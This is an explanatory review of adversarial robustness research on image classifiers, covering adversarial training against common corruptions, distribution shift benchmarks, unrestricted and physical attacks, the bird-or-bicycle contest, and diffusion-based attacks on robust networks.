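Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps against corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that L-infinity training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and contrast changes. It cites two earlier studies that found improvements on smaller images.

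The effect depends on the corruption. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. These are eleven of their 15 corruptions, with accuracy averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Difference |
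|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% | −9.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | +23.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | +15.0 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | +14.5 |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | +12.1 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | +5.3 |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% | −2.5 |
| Elastic transformation | 86.0% | 81.8% | −4.3 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | −5.3 |
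| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | −7.9 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | −17.3 |
| Mean of all 15 | 77.3% | 81.0% | +3.7 |

Adversarial training raises mean accuracy but worsens mCE, from 100 to 108. To calculate mCE, Yin and colleagues divide the error under each corruption by the ordinary network's error and average the ratios, so the ordinary network's mCE is 100 by definition. Adversarial training roughly halves the error under shot noise, from 32% to 17%, but nearly triples it under fog, from 10% to 27%. The fog result affects mCE more because the ordinary network made so few errors there. Whether adversarial training appears to help or hurt on corruptions can therefore depend on the measure.

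Changing the brightness lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 0.2 points from its clean accuracy, so its deficit under that corruption was already present on clean images. Fog is the only one of the 15 corruptions that lowers its accuracy more than the ordinary network's (14.6 points compared with 6.3).

### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues explain these differences by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Random noise has a much larger share of its strength in high frequencies than natural images do, and many kinds of blur remove fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. If adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, it should improve accuracy on images with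 noise and blur and reduce it on images with fog and altered contrast.

When single wave patterns with an L2 norm of 4 were added to CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest. A second test added random noise with an L2 norm of 8, limited to a narrow band of frequencies. In the lowest band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one, but at high frequencies the adversarially trained network did far better.

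In the most direct test, Yin and colleagues used no adversarial training and instead trained a network with a filter in front of it that removes high frequencies from every image. Compared with the ordinary network, this raised accuracy from 56.8% to 87.7% under frosted glass blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% under shot noise, but lowered it from 90.0% to 81.9% under fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% under contrast changes. Relying on low frequencies is therefore enough to produce this pattern of gains and losses.

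The frequency explanation does not hold for fog, which is a low-frequency corruption. It predicts that training on random noise with the same frequency content as fog should make a network more robust to fog. When Yin and colleagues tried this, accuracy on fog at the highest severity fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their content in low frequencies. Fog also has a structure that random noise lacks, since it reduces contrast as well as adding a pale layer.

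Varied augmentation avoided most of the trade-off. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, raised mean accuracy to 86% and lowered mCE to 64, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes. It improved accuracy under every corruption except pixelation.

### Smaller training budgets

The standard budgets may be too large for this purpose. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies used published robust models without adjusting their budgets. On CIFAR-10-C, their ResNet-18 with standard training was 74.6% accurate. L-infinity training at 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, while training at 1/255 raised it to 82.7%.

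L2 training worked best on CIFAR-10-C with a budget of 0.1, a fifth of the RobustBench limit. The corruptions are far larger, with an average L2 change at the highest severity of 5.1 for shot noise and 10.2 for fog. Training can help against changes well beyond its budget because random changes are rarely in the most harmful direction. If training moves the nearest misclassified image further away, random noise usually also has to be larger to cause an error.

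Kireev and colleagues also tested perceptual adversarial training (PAT) and a faster method of their own, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). RLAT perturbs the network's internal activations directly, so it doesn't need to find an image that would produce the perturbed activations. The last two rows use AugMix with a penalty for inconsistent predictions.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
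|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| L-infinity | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| PAT | 93.4% | 80.6% | 71.5% | 45.2% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

Without AugMix, the four kinds of adversarial training improve accuracy by 6 to 9.5 points on CIFAR-10-C but by at most 1.3 points on ImageNet-100-C, so the CIFAR-10 result poorly predicts the gain on larger photographs. AugMix alone does better than adversarial training alone on both datasets, and adding RLAT to it helps further. Adversarial training with even the smallest L2 budget lowers accuracy under fog and contrast changes.

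PAT, which had the best union accuracy of the methods that Laidlaw and colleagues compared, does worse than plain L2 training here. The ImageNet-100 comparison is unfair to PAT because Kireev and colleagues tuned the budgets of most methods for corruptions but used an existing PAT network with a budget meant for attacks. That network still had the highest accuracy of the adversarial methods at the greatest severity, despite its low clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where they did tune PAT's budget, it still did worse than L2 training.

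### New photographs and misleading backgrounds

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that robustness to artificial changes, including image corruptions, is at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Networks with higher accuracy on the original test set usually have higher accuracy on new photographs too. The study's measure, effective robustness, is the difference between a network's accuracy on the new photographs and the accuracy predicted by a line fitted to this trend. If networks with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on the new photographs, one that scores 66% has an effective robustness of 3 points. Training on more diverse data was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts.

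Kireev and colleagues' results fit this. They tested the ImageNet-100 networks from the table above on three other datasets, including Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures of photographs with those of paintings:

| Training | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| L-infinity | 5.0% | 33.2% | 18.1% |
| L2 | 5.5% | 33.2% | 17.7% |
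| PAT | 5.4% | 34.6% | 17.7% |

No form of adversarial training changes accuracy by more than 1.5 points. PAT's result on ImageNet-R is slightly more impressive than it looks, because its clean accuracy is 15 points lower than that of the other networks. But the PAT network is a ResNet-50, while the others are smaller ResNet-18s.

Adversarial training can also make a shift more harmful. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) distinguished core features, such as the shape of a cow, from spurious ones, such as the grass that usually surrounds it. They studied linear models, in which the output is a weighted sum of the features. Training on L1 or L2 attacks increased reliance on spurious features. L-infinity training did so only when spurious features had a larger scale than core ones.

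An invented model with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is 1 for "cow", and in the training images both the shape and the grass have a value of 1. The model can put all its weight on the shape or divide it equally. Both choices give an output of 1. The middle columns show how far an attacker with a budget of ε can move the output:

| Weights (shape, grass) | L1 attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack | Output for a cow where the grass feature is −1 |
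|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ε | ε | ε | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5ε | 0.71ε | ε | 0 |

Dividing the weight makes L1 and L2 attacks less effective, because the attacker has to change two features instead of one. It makes no difference to an L-infinity attacker, who can change both features fully. But if the grass feature were twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on the grass alone would give the right output and halve the effect of an L-infinity attack. The last column shows the drawback of using the grass feature, which points the wrong way when the cow stands on a beach.

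Moayeri and colleagues also found that spurious correlations can improve adversarial robustness if they still hold in the test data. High robust accuracy on familiar images may therefore depend partly on features that don't predict the label in other images. The effect is harder to predict for deep networks that classify photographs, because their features aren't fixed in advance as they are in a linear model.

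### Robust accuracy on shifted images

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a network that resists attacks on familiar images also resists attacks on shifted ones. It covers 23 natural shifts in the data and six types of unforeseen attack, and bases its conclusions on 706 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Robustness carried over poorly to the shifted data, but a network's robust accuracy on the original test data predicted its robust accuracy on shifted data almost perfectly linearly. For example, if two networks scored 50% and 60% under attack on the original images and 25% and 30% on shifted ones, both would lose half their robust accuracy but keep their order. A leaderboard such as RobustBench can therefore help a developer choose between networks for use on shifted data, but its scores overstate how well the networks will resist attacks on that data.

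Most of the networks in the corruption experiments were ResNets trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so the results are not a reliable guide to newer models with much larger training sets. Kireev and colleagues cite evidence that training on a very large set of captioned images substantially improved CLIP's robustness to various shifts. A newer test, *CNS-Bench* (2025), uses a diffusion model to generate images with natural changes that grow continuously, so researchers can find the point at which a classifier starts to fail. To keep the generated images close to ImageNet, it first learns a representation of each ImageNet class for the diffusion model.

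### The natural change that each family resembles

A family can resemble a natural change without predicting how well a network will handle it. The table separates the two:

| Family | Natural change it resembles | Does robustness to the family predict robustness to the change? |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | sensor noise, small changes in exposure | partly: training helps with noise on CIFAR-10-C |
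| L2 | noise, dust, compression damage | partly: small training budgets help on CIFAR-10-C |
| StAdv | lens distortion, small changes of viewpoint, soft objects that bend | resemblance only |
| ReColorAdv | white balance, brighter or warmer light | resemblance only |
| ImageNet-UA | snow, low resolution, compression, damaged files | not on average: UA2 and mCE favour different networks |

The corruption closest to StAdv is the elastic transformation, which stretches and squeezes small regions of an image. Kireev and colleagues found that L2 training with a small budget improved accuracy on images corrupted this way, while the adversarial training that Yin and colleagues tested reduced it. Neither comparison included a network trained on StAdv, so they don't show whether training on warped images would help.

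ReColorAdv's closest counterparts are the brightness and contrast corruptions, because both change pixels mainly according to their colour, but most of these changes are too large for its budget. The largest lightness shift the budget allows changes a grey CIFAR-10 image by about 3.4 in L2, while the brightness corruption averages 2.3 at its mildest level and 13.0 at its most severe. A network could therefore resist ReColorAdv without having been trained on changes as large as those in an overexposed photograph.

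Training on attacked images can make a classifier more robust to natural changes even when it fails to stop attackers. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which an image gradually shifts, rotates, tilts or brightens, and counted how often a network's prediction changed from one frame to the next. Adversarial logit pairing is an L-infinity defence that encourages similar logits for an image and its attacked copy. Although attackers had already bypassed it, it made predictions considerably more stable on these sequences.

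## What the families show about unrestricted attacks

In all five families, the attacker alters an existing photograph within a budget, whereas an unrestricted attacker has no budget and doesn't need a starting photograph. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) let the attacker submit any image, provided that people agree on what it shows. For example, the attack succeeds if everyone who looks at a picture sees a bicycle but the classifier confidently answers "bird".

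A change is imperceptible only in comparison with an original image. An unrestricted attack doesn't require this comparison, so it can use a bicycle photographed from above, a bicycle covered in stickers or a photorealistic rendering of a bicycle. It can also use faint noise, if people still agree on the label.

Brown and colleagues estimate how little of this space an L-infinity test covers. They divide the number of images within 16 levels of any of 40,152 ImageNet test images by the number of possible images of that size. Their formula gives about one in 10<sup>47,354</sup> (the paper prints 10<sup>4494</sup>, which seems to be a slip). This figure is less informative than it looks, because almost all possible images are static that nobody could label.

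Fazlija and colleagues use "unrestricted" more narrowly. They require that the attacker start from an original image, that people give both versions the same label, and that the altered images look about as real as unaltered ones, but they don't limit how much the pixels change. An image of a bird with obviously wrong colours fails their definition but satisfies the 2018 one, as long as everyone still sees a bird.

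### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with one task, deciding whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. People can do this reliably for almost any image, and ordinary classifiers can reach perfect accuracy on normal test photographs.

A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and publishes its code and weights. Each attacking team may submit up to ten images a day. At least three reviewers check each image, and it counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half the picture. One confident mistake on such an image breaks the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money, and successful attackers would share the rest.

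Abstaining never counts as a mistake, so a classifier could win by abstaining on every image. To prevent this, it has to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs. It may still abstain on every image an attacker sends.

Robust accuracy normally counts abstentions as errors, so a classifier that detected every attacked image and declined to answer would score 0%, yet it could win the contest. The contest has only two outcomes, broken or unbroken, so it can't rank two classifiers that both fail on the first day. The contest's advantage is that reviewers discard any image whose label is in doubt, since such images complicate L-infinity scores near the human ceiling.

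### The warm-up and what came of it

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One searched for L-infinity perturbations with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. Another searched for L2 perturbations with the Boundary attack, which needs only the predicted label. The third was a grid search over rotations and shifts. The organisers' repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists these accuracies, with each classifier allowed to abstain on a fifth of the images:

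| Classifier | Clean | Rotations and shifts | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR adversarial training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRADES, second version | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

A perfect score here is weak evidence of robustness, since defenders knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues describe a trivial defence that stops both pixel attacks by adding random noise to each image and rounding the classifier's outputs to 0 or 1. This masks the gradients without making the classifier more robust. The defence doesn't stop the grid search, which tries every combination.

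Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the top entry in December 2019. The organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest, according to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Ecosyste.ms' catalogue copy of the repository. The repository still showed that status in July 2024 and had last been updated in September 2020. The full contest apparently never opened, so nobody knows how long the top entry would have withstood unrestricted attackers.

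### What real attackers need

Two months before the contest proposal, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most work on defences had little to do with security. They surveyed well over fifty papers, nearly all of which gave the attacker a random image and allowed only a small change to it. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes invisible, and found no compelling example. The attackers they did find had other constraints:

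| What the attacker has to do | Example | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep particular content | stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | cropping, borders, anything viewers will tolerate |
| Avoid suspicion | walk past a face-recognition camera and a guard despite a ban | any disguise that looks like an ordinary face |
| Deliver some kind of content | send an advertisement as image spam | the whole picture |
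| Only fool the system | unlock a stolen phone that checks the owner's face | anything |

Gilmer and colleagues call these scenarios sketches, and some rest on guesses about what an attacker would prefer. But people had already carried out the copyright and spam attacks, and hackers had demonstrated the attack on phones.

Papers on defences often cite a different example, a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either would be easier and more reliable, and would require no knowledge of machine learning. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

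An attacker who doesn't need a particular image can also submit unaltered ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, fooled it with a granola bar and a traffic cone. Adversarial training can make this easier. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabels 12.7% of unaltered test images, so an attacker needs about 8 tries on average. The same architecture with ordinary training mislabels 4.8%, so the attacker needs about 21.

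In the same paper, however, co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that the number of possible errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He says developers should weigh clean accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect attacks. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 76% and raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 36%. It loses 4 points on clean images and gains 36 on attacked ones, so it is worthwhile if attackers supply more than 4/(4 + 36), or 10%, of all images. For adversarial logit pairing, the L-infinity defence mentioned earlier, the paper reports a break-even point of 7.1%. The true figure is probably higher, because other researchers bypassed that defence with stronger attacks.

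### Small changes as a first test

Carlini and colleagues accept that limits such as L-infinity and L2 don't match real threats well, but defend these limits because they are precise enough to test and because a classifier that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise treat resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They also argue that nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing, so a proof has to use a simpler criterion.

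The claim that a classifier that fails against small changes will also fail against unrestricted attacks is correct if the attacker can set every pixel, for example by uploading a file. That attacker can make every small change as well as many larger ones, and giving an attacker more options cannot raise a classifier's worst-case accuracy.

The claim that a classifier which fails the L-infinity test will also fail against unrestricted attacks is weaker when the attacker can only put a sticker on a street sign. This attacker can't adjust each of 150,528 values by a few levels, and changes in lighting and viewing angle would disturb such a fine pattern anyway. A classifier could therefore fail the L-infinity test and still resist every sticker. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the usual threat model gives attackers too much control over the input as well as too little freedom.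 The claim also fails where a classifier may abstain, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

Researchers also hoped that a solution for small changes would extend to larger ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, those who introduced the small-change problem intended it as a toy version with an easy test, but the solutions did not seem to generalise. They attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under its own L-infinity limit. Their attack changed only background pixels more than a distance of 2 from the digit's bright strokes. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. An even simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the network's weights and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

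Even the toy problem of robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, according to *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about attacks on language models. The paper also warns that progress is harder to track on less clearly defined problems. This supports keeping the small-perturbation tests, but only as one kind of test among several.

### Patches and physical objects

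A patch attack changes a small part of the picture as much as it likes and leaves the rest alone. The attacker usually wants to print the patch and use it in many scenes, so the search looks for one pattern $p$ that works on average:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L\left(f(A(x, p, t)),\, y\right)\right]$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch onto a photograph $x$ with correct label $y$, and $t$ stands for a random position, size, angle and brightness. Averaging over $t$ favours patterns that still work when the camera moves or the light changes.

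Even a small patch far exceeds the usual budgets. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers 5% of a 224-by-224 image. If it turns a black area white, the L2 norm of the change is 86.6, about 29 times the largest radius in the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues. Neither StAdv nor ReColorAdv can create such a patch. The most similar attack in ImageNet-UA is Prison, which alters only the bars it places over an image.

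Mangal and colleagues list several physical attacks, including glasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. These examples show that such attacks are possible, but not that an attacker would choose them. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, expect an attacker at a checkpoint with a human guard to prefer a good prosthetic disguise to strange glasses, because the disguise would also fool the guard.

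### Attribute editing and generated images

Attackers can also change what a picture contains without changing how people would label it. In attribute editing, the attacker uses an image generator with a control for a feature such as hair colour, and searches for a setting that causes the classifier to make an error. A face-recognition system should still identify the same person when their hair colour changes.

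A generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image. The attacker finds a code that reproduces a photograph, then searches for a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier mislabel $G(z+\delta)$. The attacks in ImageNet-UA have a similar structure, but they use hand-written programs whose possible effects are clear in advance, such as a snow program that can only add snow. But a small change to a latent code might alter the background, the shape of an object or the object itself, so a limit on $\delta$ doesn't restrict the pixels or the label in any simple way.

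Early attacks of this kind used GANs, an older type of image generator, and their image quality was limited, according to *ScoreAdv*. Newer attacks, such as *ScoreAdv*, use diffusion models. At each denoising step, after the diffusion model has removed some noise, the attack uses the classifier's gradient to push the unfinished image towards a chosen wrong label. The remaining steps can then work these changes into natural-looking detail, which they couldn't do if the attack altered only the finished image.

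### Three diffusion attacks on a robust network

Fazlija and colleagues' human study of colour attacks also covered three diffusion attacks. All of them targeted the same L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, which RobustBench ranked as the most robust ResNet-50 at 4/255. The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs, each showing a single object that the network recognised.

The 2025 version of DiffAttack encodes the photograph with a diffusion model and optimises the latent code directly. It keeps the layout intact by using the model's attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to each other and to a text description.

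ACA (2023) also searches the latent space of a diffusion model. Calculating a gradient through every denoising step would take a lot of computation, so ACA uses an approximation that skips most of it.

AdvPP, from 2024, treats the attack as a matter of probability. It draws images from

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})$$

The first factor is high when the classifier gives the wrong label $y_{\text{tar}}$, and the second is high when the image keeps the meaning of the original $x_{\text{ori}}$. Suppose one image scores 0.9 for fooling the classifier and 0.1 for keeping the meaning, while another scores 0.5 and 0.4. Their products are 0.09 and 0.20, so AdvPP is more likely to produce the second image, even though the first is better at fooling the classifier.

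Fifty participants per attack rated how real the images looked, again from −2 to +2. The last column gives the share of attacked images that GPT-4o, a model that can read both text and images, rated as modified:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |
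| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |

Participants could tell the attacked images from real ones in all three cases, with gaps far above the 0.2 points that Fazlija and colleagues allow. AdvPP's images looked the most real, but it fooled the network on only about 240 photographs. Giving more weight to the classifier might raise AdvPP's success rate but make its images less convincing. The main comparison also doesn't include an undefended network under the same attacks, so we can't tell from the success rates how much L-infinity training helped.

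These results also don't establish that people would still give the images their original labels, because participants were asked only whether a picture looked modified, not what it showed. This is a serious gap for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images with only a vague resemblance to the originals. If some of them no longer show the original object, the network should have changed its prediction for those images, and the 42.8% figure is too high.

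The evidence in the original papers is also open to doubt. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the designers of DiffAttack and ACA relied on automated measures of image quality, while AdvPP's designers used human raters. Automated measures can be badly wrong. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them, Natural Color Fool ranked best of the six attacks in the study, although people had rated its images lowest. Asking several people to label each image, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest, would be a better check.

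### What a good score predicts

Laidlaw and colleagues came closest to testing the same networks on both narrow and broad attacks. Their most robust ImageNet-100 network, trained with PAT, had a union accuracy of 32.5% on the five narrower attacks and an accuracy of 2.4% under LPA, the attack with an LPIPS budget. The L2-trained network scored 12.3% and 0.5%. The PAT-trained network did better on both tests, but both networks failed almost completely under LPA.

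LPA is not fully unrestricted, because it limits how much it can change an image. An attacker without that limit could submit the same images and many others, so accuracy would be at most 2.4% if people still agreed on the images' labels. That condition is plausible but untested, because Laidlaw and colleagues asked viewers whether LPA's images looked different from the originals, not what the images showed.

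The ResNet-50 in the study by Fazlija and colleagues is a second example. It had a good L-infinity score for its architecture, but Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92.2% of the photographs. If an attacker could choose among all six attacks, the model would classify at most 7.8% of the photographs correctly, again assuming that people would still give the altered photographs their original labels.

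Low scores on the five families are more informative than high ones. If an attacker can set every pixel and the classifier can't abstain, a network's accuracy under unrestricted attack can't be higher than its lowest score, leaving aside images whose label has changed. A high score doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy under such attacks.

None of these studies tested a range of networks against all five families and also against patches, attribute edits or diffusion attacks. Fazlija and colleagues used one adversarially trained network, and Gilmer and colleagues tested their background attack on one MNIST network. We therefore don't know whether a network that ranks higher on the five families would also rank higher against these other attacks.
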